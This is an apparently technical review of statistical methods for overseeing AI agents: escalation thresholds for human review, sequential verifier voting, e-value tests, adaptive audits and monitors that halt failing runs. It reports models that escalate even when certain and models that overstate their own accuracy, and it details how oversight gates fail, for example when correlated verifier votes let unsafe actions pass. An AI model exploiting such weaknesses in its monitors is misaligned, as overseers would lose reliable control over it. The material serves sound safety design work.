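Suppose the only possible check is a review by a person who is always right, and the agent acts unless it asks for one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best rule for this case. If a review costs $c_\ell$ and acting wrongly costs $c_w$, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below

$$\tau^*=1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

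At the threshold $\tau^*$, the expected cost of acting, $(1-\tau^*)c_w$, equals the cost of the review. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 100, the agent should escalate any action it is less than 99% sure about.

The formula overstates the value of a real reviewer. In the running payment example, an infallible reviewer would remove the whole expected loss of 2.0. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones, roughly the rates in Anthropic's data, would lower it only to 1.875. That review is worth at most 0.125, barely more than the cost of one query to the automated verifier.

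DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the threshold language models use by default. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was for that kind of case. The model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating, and the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

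These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would usually escalate even when certain. Model size and family predicted little, as GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%. The baseline prompts didn't specify how bad an error was relative to a review, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a 53% threshold implies that an error is about twice as bad as a review, and a 91% threshold implies that it is about 11 times as bad. A developer who swaps one model for another could change this ratio without noticing. The models were small or well behind today's best, so the numbers probably won't carry over to newer ones.

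The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as a review, which makes 75% the best threshold. GPT-5-mini made the choice with the lower expected cost in 64.7% of cases without this information and in 87.1% with both the information and more reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both, but hardly at all with either alone. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked calculations raised its score to nearly 100%, including on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. However, the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to multiply and compare. Without that figure, the model used its own estimate, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

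Estimating the probability therefore seems to be harder than using it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they examined. They prove that a constant overestimate lowers the effective threshold by the same amount. If the threshold should be 99% and the agent is overconfident by five points, it will act when its true probability of being right is as low as 94%. At that point it accepts an expected loss of 6 to avoid a review that costs 1.

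Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, reached a similar conclusion from a different task. In one of their games, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each check multiplies the agent's eventual reward by a factor γ below 1. The best policy is to guess as soon as one box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most probable box. A small reasoning model could follow this policy when the prompt gave the probabilities. On factual questions, where it had to judge its own knowledge, its stated confidence was far off. Correcting that confidence against past results cut the calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029. Agents given such estimates made better choices about when to gather information, which ordinary reinforcement learning had not taught them to do.

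### How the stakes change the value of a check

A check can be pointless because the stakes are too low or too high. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that remembers a delivery address from sixty days ago. The memory is equally reliable whatever the agent is shipping. For routine documents, confirming the address is more trouble than an occasional mistake, but for a valuable parcel the agent should confirm it, and decline to ship if it can't.

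They work out the range of stakes in which a single imperfect check is worthwhile. Let κ be the cost of declining and θ the loss from acting on a false memory. Let $p^+$ be the probability that the memory is false after the check confirms it, and $p^-$ the probability after the check contradicts it. Verification can pay only if

$$\frac{\kappa}{p^-}\le\theta\le\frac{\kappa}{p^+}$$

Below this range the agent would act even after a contradiction, and above it the agent would decline even after a confirmation. The resources the check uses narrow the range further.

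The same is true of the payment in the running example if the gate can check only once. With the other numbers unchanged, the check is worth its cost of 0.1 only when a false approval costs between about 42 and 718. Above 718, the gate should block the payment without checking, because one safe vote can't make it safe enough to approve.

Repeating independent checks makes checking worthwhile at much higher stakes. If the loss from a false approval is 1,000 instead of 100, the gate needs five straight safe votes instead of three, and the expected loss is still far lower than from blocking every payment. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the loss. So whether very high stakes call for more checking or for outright refusal depends mostly on whether further checks bring new evidence, which asking the same model again may not do.

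Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard on cases where the action and memory stayed the same and only the size of the loss changed. It verified 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. At high loss, it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. At medium loss, AMV-Guard also let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases, because the loss was too small to justify the checks that would have prevented them.

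The gate, AMV-Guard, was also tested in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. Acting without checks did harm in two-thirds of cases, so the test was probably much more dangerous than ordinary use. AMV-Guard approved no harmful action in the cases it could judge, and its checks cost 33.9% less than those of a version that chose all its checks in advance. Harm still occurred in 7% of full runs, partly because the agent had misunderstood the task. In AppWorld, a second environment, a simplified version of the gate approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases. Its checks cost 21.3% less than checks chosen in advance, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). These differences are uncertain because the test included only 100 tasks.

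### One person and many agents

The escalation formula treats the loss from a review as constant, but when several agents share one reviewer, every question also delays the others. If this raises the loss from a review from 1 to 3 while the loss from an error stays at 100, the confidence an agent needs to act without review falls from 99% to 97%. The agents may then act alone on decisions three times as risky because the reviewer is busier, even though the actions are no safer than before.

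Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who oversees several agents, each missing one piece of information. In each period an agent can search its records, continue with other work, or submit a question. The person is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question per period. Searching costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, which falls after each failure because the information may not be in the records at all. An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching while its question waits as long as

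$$q\left(\eta+\frac{w}{a}\right)>c$$

where η is the cost of the person's answer and $w$ is the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. With both costs at 1, a person available half the time and a search at 0.1, the agent in their example keeps searching until five attempts have failed.

The agent also has to consider the cost of interrupting the person. In the same example, it asks immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, and after three failed searches if it costs 8. An agent with other work to do can ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one case, an extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

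A system also can't rank questions by urgency alone. In the paper's example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and then turn to the third task, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records.

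Wang and colleagues estimate the delay cost added when two tasks share one person. If both agents can only wait, this added cost is the smaller of their delay costs per period multiplied by the average wait. For example, it is 2 if the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy built on these estimates came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking.

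Most of that saving came from deciding sensibly when each agent should search or ask. With three or four tasks, a policy that did this but ignored the delay to other agents cost only about 1% more, but with 48 tasks, accounting for the delay saved 12%. When language models carried out procurement tasks, the saving was 11.2% when a person's time was scarce and searches were costly. This saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks, but the model had predicted a similar 9.4%.

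In the model, the person always answers correctly. This is too optimistic for approvals, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed more dangerous commands as a session went on. If that pattern is general, each question also makes later answers less reliable, so asking does more harm than the delay alone.

### Which verifier to query next

The discussion so far has assumed that the gate has one source of evidence at a time, but it can often choose among several models, programs and people that differ in price, speed and accuracy. In 1959 the statistician Herman Chernoff extended Wald's method to this problem by letting the tester use earlier results to choose the next experiment.

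Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, apply the idea to language models. They measure each model by its cost per unit of evidence, which is the price of a query divided by the average amount it adds to the log likelihood ratio in favor of the truth. Each model has one cost when the action is safe and another when it is unsafe. Their policy queries the model with the lowest cost for whichever case the evidence currently favors. It also accounts for response times through a penalty for waiting.

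A verifier that recognizes fewer safe actions can be better at confirming that an action is safe. The running verifier's mirror image votes "safe" on only 70% of safe actions, but also on only 10% of unsafe ones. On a safe action, the mirror image adds an average of 1.03 to the total per query, while the running verifier adds 0.79. The mirror image's safe votes are rarer, but each multiplies the odds that the action is safe by seven instead of three. At equal prices, a gate should therefore query the stricter verifier when an action looks safe and the more permissive one when it looks unsafe.

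Li and colleagues prove that as the permitted error shrinks, the cost of the two-model policy approaches the lowest possible cost, however many models are available. An exactly optimal policy may need all of them, so the two-model policy can be much simpler. Using only the best single model can be much worse. In their example, each of two models provides evidence five times faster under one hypothesis than under the other. Using either one alone costs three times as much as switching between them, or thirteen times as much if the penalty for waiting grows with the square of the delay.

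They also compare sequential querying with a plan that fixes all the queries in advance. When each answer carries little information and the permitted error is very small, the fixed plan needs four times as many queries. This is a limiting case, and the gap was smaller with the stronger verifier and looser error limits in the previous section.

The policy was tested in a simulation based on how accurately 18 language models judged solutions to university-level mathematics problems. At strict confidence levels, the two-model policy usually came within a few percent of a benchmark that could use all 18. The simulation drew every answer independently from the measured accuracy rates, so it assumed that repeated queries to the same model bring new evidence. The experiment shows that two models are enough if this assumption holds, but it didn't test the assumption.

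### Can severe harm have a price?

All of these calculations need a number for the loss from a false approval. Choosing one is reasonable for a mistaken refund, but many people would say that no such number exists for a leaked medical record or a death, or that it would be wrong to choose one.

If the loss from harm is unlimited, the gate never approves anything. No finite number of safe votes brings the probability of harm to zero, so the expected loss from approving stays unlimited. Anyone who lets an agent act has accepted some probability of harm in exchange for some benefit.

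The usual reply is that every threshold already implies relative losses for the two kinds of error. A gate that approves actions with up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, and blocks the rest, treats a false approval as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Wald and Wolfowitz's result extends this to sequential tests, since every SPRT is optimal for some losses. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies how to infer the losses that would explain a decision-maker's stopping behavior. Its analysis can set the loss for each observation to 1, because multiplying all the losses by the same positive number doesn't change which decisions are optimal.

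This reply is right about consistency but doesn't justify any particular weighting of the two errors. A designer who set a threshold by instinct may never have compared them, and the threshold may imply a ratio that nobody would defend. Calculating that ratio is still useful because it can expose contradictions. If one gate implies that leaking a customer's data is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and another in the same company implies 5,000 times, at least one of them probably needs to change.

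A rough estimate of the loss may be enough when checks are cheap and independent. In the running example, a tenfold increase in the loss adds only two safe votes to the number required. The estimate matters much more when the check is a costly human review, because a tenfold increase in the loss lowers the acceptable risk tenfold, from 1% to 0.1% in the earlier example.

A designer can also combine numerical losses, assigned to outcomes such as delay or injury, with a fixed limit on risk. AMV-Guard lets an agent act only if the probability of serious harm is at most 5%, however favorable the expected losses are. The expected loss from acting must also stay within a set maximum and be no higher than the expected loss from declining. The assigned losses determine which checks are worth running. A fixed limit suits people who trust the loss they assign to a delay more than the loss they assign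 to an injury. They still have to choose the limit, and neither the limit nor the assigned losses account for harms left out of the model, such as damage to a reputation.

The best rule also depends on whose losses the designer counts. The operator of a gate pays for the checks and hears from annoyed users when it blocks safe actions, but a false approval may mostly hurt someone else. If the operator bore only 20 of the running example's loss of 100 from a false approval, it would minimize its own losses by approving after a single safe vote. That rule would approve at least 30% of unsafe payments, compared with 4.9% under the rule based on the full loss.

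## What if the evidence is examined after every step?

With Wald's test, the tester can check the evidence after every vote because the thresholds account for repeated checks. An ordinary significance test assumes that the tester chooses a sample size in advance and tests once. If the tester instead checks as the data arrive and stops at the first significant result, the error rate is much higher than the stated one.

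### How repeated checks add up

Developers are likely to test agents this way. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships when the number looks good enough. Suppose the team ships once it can reject, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that the agent's pass rate is at most 80%. Each time the team checks the results, an agent whose true pass rate is 80% or lower has another chance to pass the test by luck.

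Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the classic analysis of this problem in 1969. For evenly spaced looks at normally distributed data, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a true null about 8% of the time with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. McPherson explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. He also proposed using a stricter threshold at each look, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025). With ten planned looks, a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall rate at 5%.

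More looks at the data produce more false positives. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with 100 looks and got false positives in 37.6% of them. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that a false rejection eventually becomes certain if the sample size has no limit. This happens because a tester who never stops gets an unlimited number of chances at a false positive. Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, the old data make up only 1% of it, so the new result is nearly independent of the old one and has roughly a 5% chance of being significant.

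McPherson's remedy requires the tester to plan each look at the evidence in advance. This suits a clinical trial better than an agent that may run for months while several people watch it.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A different remedy, taken from gambling, has a bettor start with 1 unit of money and bet against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the null were true. If the bettor makes a lot of money, the null is probably false.

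The verifier from the earlier sections votes "safe" on 90% of safe actions and 30% of unsafe ones. The null hypothesis is that the action is unsafe, so a ticket that pays 1 unit on a "safe" vote has a fair price of 0.30 under the null. The bettor spends six-sevenths of their money on tickets and keeps the rest. A "safe" vote then triples their money, and a flag leaves one-seventh of it. On an unsafe action, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. On a safe action, it is about 2.7.

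For any yes-or-no outcome, the bettor's wealth after $n$ observations is

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(y_i-p_0)\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $p_0$ is the success rate under the null, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. Here $p_0$ is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 20/7. The resulting multipliers, 3 and 1/7, are the likelihood ratios that Wald's test uses.

The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if the null is true, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short. Suppose the bettor stops betting on reaching 1/α and holds the money from then on. Every bet was fair, so the average wealth after $n$ observations is still at most 1. A bettor who has reached the target has at least 1/α, and nobody has less than zero. Therefore

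$$1\ \ge\ E[W_n]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\text{target reached by observation } n)$$

and the probability is at most α. This is true for every $n$, so it is true however long the betting goes on.

With α at 1%, the gate can approve an action when the wealth reaches 100. It can check after every vote, pause, or collect more votes than planned, and it will still approve at most 1% of unsafe actions.

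### E-values, p-values and confidence sequences

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general theory. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose average under the null is at most 1. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value no matter when or why one stops. The bettor's wealth is the simplest example. If the null covers several possibilities, the bettor can play a separate game against each and report the lowest wealth.

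An always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the bettor's highest wealth so far. If that wealth peaked at 34.7, the p-value is 2.9%. Under the null, the chance that the p-value ever falls to 5% or below is at most 5%. Ramesh Johari and colleagues developed these p-values in *Always Valid Inference* for A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product and tend to watch the results as they come in.

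A confidence sequence gives a range of plausible values after each observation. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains the true value. Herbert Robbins and his collaborators introduced the idea in the 1960s. Such a sequence can be built by betting against each possible value separately and dropping a value once the wealth from betting against it reaches 20 times its starting amount.

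Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks without causing harm. If each bettor spreads their bets evenly over all possible harm rates, the confidence sequence includes rates up to 7.3%. An ordinary 95% interval ends at 3.6%, but it is valid only if the tester planned in advance to stop at 100 tasks. Betting more on low harm rates would narrow the gap.

E-values also let people set the stakes after seeing the evidence. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) proves that if the permitted average loss under the null is $\ell$, one may safely take any action that would lose at most $\ell$ times the e-value. A gate that tolerates an average loss of 1 dollar per unsafe request could let an agent spend 27 dollars after three straight safe votes and 243 dollars after five. Because the e-value averages at most 1 on unsafe requests, the average loss is at most 1 dollar. If 1/p replaces the e-value in this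 rule, the average loss can exceed the limit, and in Grünwald's example with three levels of action it is 2.6 times the limit.

Grünwald also warns that systematic work on e-values began only in 2019, and that no good e-value exists yet for many testing problems that have a standard p-value.

### How to choose the bets

Any sequence of fair bets keeps the error guarantee, even one that stakes nothing and so can never lead to an approval. Good bets make the wealth grow quickly when the null hypothesis is false. Because each result multiplies the wealth, the usual goal is to maximize its average logarithm. If the alternative is known exactly, the best bet is the likelihood ratio, as Ramdas and colleagues explain.

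In the running example, a bettor who maximizes average wealth stakes everything on each vote being safe. Each safe vote multiplies the money by 3.33, but a single flag leaves the bettor with nothing, and no number of later safe votes could then approve the action.

The alternative usually isn't known. The designer may know that the verifier passes at most 30% of unsafe actions but not know how often it passes safe ones. The bettor can then divide the starting money among several strategies, each suited to a different rate, and add up the results. The next table compares the original bet with an even three-way split among bets suited to rates of 50%, 70% and 90%.

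| Query | Vote | Bet suited to 90% | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 2 | flag | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 3 | safe | 1.29 | 1.87 |
| 4 | safe | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| 5 | safe | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| 6 | safe | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| 7 | safe | 104 (approve) | 62.9 |
| 8 | safe | | 166 (approve) |

The mixture always has at least a third of the wealth of its best component, so it trails by at most a factor of three. One safe vote multiplies the wealth of the 90% bet by the same amount. But the mixture still works if the 90% guess is wrong. If the verifier passes only 60% of safe actions, the 90% bet loses money in the long run, while the mixture reaches 100 after about 30 votes.

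The bettor can also estimate the rate from earlier votes and bet accordingly. Each bet must depend only on earlier observations. *Optimal e-value testing for properly constrained hypotheses* (Clerico, 2024) builds this rule into the definition of the game. Suppose someone waited for each vote and then credited whichever of the three bets had done best. On an unsafe action, a safe vote would multiply the wealth by 3 and a flag by 0.71, for an average of 1.4. After ten votes the average wealth would be about 29, even though the null was true.

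Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the guarantee on simulated agents. The null hypothesis was that the agent's pass rate is at most 80%, and the test certified an agent when the wealth reached 20. They ran 8,000 agents with a pass rate of exactly 80% through 500 tasks each, using six different bet sizes. The test wrongly certified at most 4.71% of them at any bet size, below the 5% limit.

Their paper also concludes that a badly chosen bet can take 28 times as long to certify an agent, 403.9 tasks instead of 14.6. But every simulated agent was at the null, so these are the average times to a wrongful certification. For an agent that passes 90% of tasks, the best bet takes about 82 tasks and the smallest bet in the simulation about 256. The bet that averaged 14.6 tasks in the simulation is the worst for such agents because it loses 99% of the wealth at each failure. About 23% of them would pass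 after 14 straight successes, and most of the rest would never pass.

### Approve, block or continue

A bettor who bets against "unsafe" can justify approval, but low wealth doesn't justify blocking, because the bets may have been poor or the votes few. To get all three outcomes of a sequential test, the gate needs another bettor, who bets against "safe". The gate approves when the wealth against "unsafe" reaches 1/α, blocks when the wealth against "safe" reaches 1/β, and otherwise asks for another vote. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false approval to α and of a false alarm to β.

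In the running example, these thresholds are 100 and 20. If both bettors use the likelihood ratio, each one's wealth is always the reciprocal of the other's, and their combined test is equivalent to an SPRT with the strict thresholds given earlier.

The pair becomes more informative when the bettors adapt. The verifier passes the earlier ambiguous action 64% of the time, and Wald's test decides it largely by chance. Bettors who learn this rate can make money against both hypotheses, because both are false. At best, the wealth against "safe" reaches its threshold after about 12 votes and the wealth against "unsafe" after about 19. A gate that acts on the first crossing will usually block. If it keeps collecting votes and both cross, the verifier's behavior fits neither hypothesis, which is a good reason to escalate. The gate can also escalate before either crossing without weakening the guarantee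 on its own approvals and blocks.

Designers can apply the same tools to an agent's whole trajectory or to the stream of actions it releases, as later sections describe.

### An audit with two opposed hypotheses

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses paired e-processes to decide whether an AI system passes an audit. Expert grading is expensive, so auditors often review only 10 to 50 cases. They choose new cases based on earlier results and stop when they have seen enough, which ordinary tests don't allow.

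The paper defines a failure mode as a group of inputs (at least 5% of the total in the experiments) on which the system scores below a target. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, so rejecting it means the system fails. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a set budget of cases, so rejecting it means the system passes. The two nulls can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error limit without a correction for running two tests.

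The audit can fail a system at any time but can't properly pass one until the budget is spent. Before then, the auditor might still find a problem, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can pass a good system more than 5% of the time. If the target is 85%, a system performing exactly at the target has more than a 5% chance of getting 18 answers in a row right, so a system needs at least 19 correct answers after the budget is spent. With a budget of 40 cases, it can't pass before case 59.

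In the main experiment, the researchers used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated whether a system answered each one correctly. Simulated accuracy was at least 85% in biology and physics. In chemistry it varied by version, from 25–40% in the worst to above 90% in a version with no failure mode. An automated auditor retrained a small model after every graded answer to predict where the system would do badly, then used the predictions to choose the next question. Each audit could grade up to 250 answers, and the researchers ran 100 audits per setting.

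The adaptive auditor found failure modes much more often than strategies fixed in advance. The best e-process estimated the failure rate as it went and spread its bets over different starting times, since the auditor might need time to find the failure mode. When the tested version had no failure mode, no method reported one. The abstract's figure of "as few as 20 observations" needs some care, because the fastest results, at 15 to 25 observations, came from an auditor that already knew where the failure was.

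Another experiment tested a real language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' housing, drug use and safety from 81 clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories, and 11 of the 28 categories fell below the 83% target. The auditor had no access to the scores by category, but it learned to sample the weak categories most often (accuracy and sampling frequency had a correlation of −0.84).

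Passing is less reassuring. Fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failure mode, because they rarely found it. The test also sets a fairly low bar. Once the budget is spent, the auditor's null is that every group the auditor picks scores below the target, which is false if even one group meets it. The 5% limit therefore applies to wrongly rejecting this claim about the auditor's search, and doesn't limit how often an unsafe system gets approved. Zhou and colleagues prove that testing this null is equivalent to testing whether the system is unsafe only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor's search is sure to home in on a failure mode when there is one.

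### What continuous checking costs

If both hypotheses are exact, anytime validity requires almost no extra observations, because the likelihood ratio in Wald's test is already an e-process. More observations are needed when the bettor has to hedge. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) compares Wald's test with a mixture version on data from a marketing experiment. Wald's test used up to 14% more observations than the theoretical minimum for the requested error rates, and the mixture used up to 62% more. Much of the excess arose because the tests made fewer errors than the limits allowed. Compared with the minimum for the error rates they actually achieved, Wald's test used at most 0.8% more observations and the mixture at most 9.1% more.

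Patra and Jha's e-value test was also conservative in simulation. With 100 looks at the data, its false positive rate was 2.2%, below the allowed 5%.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the power of a fixed-sample test, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. For one small effect, the fixed-sample test had 90% power, while an e-process test allowed up to 510 observations had only 44%. The paper's own method, which repeatedly predicts whether the fixed-sample test would reject the null hypothesis, had 91%.

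*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that a test with a maximum sample size can avoid the loss of power. Any valid fixed test can become an anytime-valid one that gives the same answer at the end. In the running example, the fixed test takes 11 votes and approves the action if at least eight are safe. An unsafe action starts with a 0.43% chance of approval, which rises to 5.8% if the first three votes are safe. Dividing the current chance by the starting chance gives 13.5, which is the wealth of a bettor who stakes everything on the final result.

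This bettor has the same power as the fixed test but loses most of the speed of Wald's test. At an error limit of 0.43%, its wealth reaches the threshold only after eight safe votes, when approval is already certain, while Wald's test can approve after five.

These results are compatible. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, show that every sequential test can be obtained using e-processes, so the 44% power reflects one choice of bets, not a limit of the method. The right bets depend on whether and when the checking will end. A payment gate with a deadline has a maximum number of votes and can choose its bets to work well at that number. A monitor for a deployed agent usually has no last observation, so its test must stay valid indefinitely, which reduces its power. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that if people check the evidence only at scheduled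 times, thresholds designed for that schedule can be more powerful than a single e-value threshold.

Some of the waste comes from overshoot. After four safe votes in the running example, the bettor has 81, and another safe vote would bring 243 although approval needs only 100. Capping that payoff at 100 lets the bettor put more money on a flag, which would then leave about 73 instead of 11.6. After that flag, the gate could approve with one more safe vote instead of two, and the bets are still fair. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) turns this idea into a test that strictly guarantees both error rates and typically stops sooner than Wald's.

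### What the guarantee still assumes

Unlike the SPRT, an e-process doesn't require a stopping rule chosen in advance or an exact alternative hypothesis. The chance of a safe vote on an unsafe action can also change from query to query, as long as it never exceeds 30%.

The limit on false approvals still depends on that 30% being accurate. If the verifier actually passes 40% of unsafe actions, the limit in the running example rises from 1% to about 4.5%, even with independent votes.

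Bhardwaj and colleagues emphasize that their certificate doesn't require outcomes to be independent. This is true in a narrow sense, because the null hypothesis must limit the chance of success at every step given everything observed so far, not just on average. They illustrate the difference with a sequence in which the first outcome is a coin flip and every later outcome copies it. Each outcome on its own has a 50% chance of success, but the test wrongly certifies half the time instead of 5%.

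Asking one model about the same action repeatedly can come close to this. Suppose the verifier always passes the same 30% of unsafe actions and always flags the other 70%. Its average error rate is still 30%. But after one safe vote on an unsafe action, the chance of another is 100%, so four more votes raise the bettor's wealth from 3 to 243. The gate would approve 30% of unsafe actions, which is thirty times the limit.

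## Can a test stop an agent that is failing partway through a task?

The scores a verifier gives to successive steps of a task can share the same mistake, just as repeated answers about one action can. If an agent misreads its instructions at the start, every later score may reflect that error. A test that multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for each score would count the same evidence many times. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, posted December 2025, revised May 2026) avoids this by treating all the scores so far as one observation.

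After each step, the test either halts the run or lets it continue. Its null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so it is designed to halt at most a fraction β of the runs that would have succeeded.

### Turning scores into evidence

After $t$ steps with scores $S_1,\dots,S_t$, the test calculates the density ratio

$$M_t=\frac{p(S_1,\dots,S_t\mid\text{failure})}{p(S_1,\dots,S_t\mid\text{success})}$$

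$M_t$ is the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence. If the designer knew both densities, $M_t$ would be an e-process, and by Ville's inequality the test could halt a run whenever $M_t$ reached 1/β, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

Nobody knows these densities, but Bayes' rule means that a classifier can estimate their ratio. Let $g_t$ be the classifier's probability of success given the scores so far, and let π be the share of all runs that succeed. Then

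$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and after four steps the classifier estimates that the current run has a 10% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen from 2:3 to 9:1, so the estimated ratio is 13.5. The researchers train a separate logistic regression for each step. They need only one label per past run, showing whether the final answer was correct, while training a verifier to grade steps usually requires a label for every step.

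### A threshold taken from successful runs

Classifier errors invalidate the false alarm guarantee of the 1/β threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the classifier estimates a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 10%. The estimated ratio is then 28.5 instead of 13.5, and the test halts a run it should have let continue. If the classifier overstated every ratio this much, the threshold would guarantee only that the false alarm rate is at most about 10.6%, not 5%.

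This also happens in practice. *E-valuator* tested a randomized version of the 1/β threshold on six datasets, and it exceeded its limit on four. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the plain version. It exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on mathematics problems solved by a small Mistral model, but stayed within them in the paper's other experiments.

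The remedy is to set the threshold using past successful runs. The test halts a run if the ratio ever exceeds the threshold, so only the run's highest ratio matters. The researchers set aside successful runs that the classifier hasn't seen, record the highest ratio in each, and choose a threshold that few of these highest ratios exceed.

The limit on false alarms holds however bad the classifier is, because its errors affect the calibration runs and future runs alike. It holds even if the score isn't a likelihood ratio, because it comes from the sample of successful runs. The density ratio only helps the test catch more failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same whole-run calibration to limit false alarms when monitoring robots.

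A separate limit on each step would not be enough, because false alarms can add up over a run. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass only 96% if they reject different runs.

### How many successful runs it takes

An unlucky calibration sample can produce a threshold that is too low, so *E-valuator* splits the 5% limit into a false alarm rate of 4.5% and a 0.5% chance that such a sample pushes the true rate above 4.5%.

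The highest threshold available is the largest maximum among the $n$ successful runs. That is still too low if all $n$ runs happen to fall in the lower 95.5% of the distribution, which has probability $0.955^n$. Keeping this probability to 0.5% requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.005}{\ln 0.955}\approx 115.1$$

or 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never halts anything. The researchers also use half of their calibration data to train the classifier, so they need about 232 successful runs in total. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would have to complete about 390 tasks, and somebody would have to grade them all.

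With exactly 116 runs, the test halts a new run only if it looks worse than any of the 116 did at its worst moment. With 500 runs, ten can lie above the threshold, which is 2% rather than 5%. A 1% limit would require at least 765 successful runs just to set the threshold.

A weaker guarantee needs far less data. A new successful run has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of scoring higher than all of $n$ similar runs, so 19 runs are enough to hold false alarms to 5% on average. That average is over all the samples the designer might have drawn. About 38% of them would give a true false alarm rate above 5%, and about 14% would give one above 10%. This may be acceptable when the test is used to save computing costs, but if a designer calibrates the test once and then deploys it for months, its false alarm rate for that whole period depends on a single sample.

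### How well the test catches failures

The experiments paired three agents with verifiers. For two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the chance of success after each tool call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, solved problems step by step without tools, and a model trained to grade reasoning scored each step. The six datasets covered mathematics and question answering. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

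The next table shows the results with false alarms limited to 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Method | Failures caught | Successful runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier, halting below a 40% chance of success | 84% | 60% |
| Randomized 1/β threshold | 84% | 41% |
| *E-valuator* | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score with a threshold from successful runs | 36% | 12% |

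The last two methods use the same kind of threshold, so the density ratio accounts for the difference between them. A fourth baseline, which recalibrated the verifier's probabilities, also exceeded its limits. Across all six datasets, E-valuator stayed within its limit at every level tested and caught at least as many failures as any other method that did so.

However, 40% is a very loose limit, and few users would accept losing almost a third of an agent's good work. The verifiers were also weak. Each scored a random successful run above a random failing one between 59% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A better verifier would catch more failures at the same limit.

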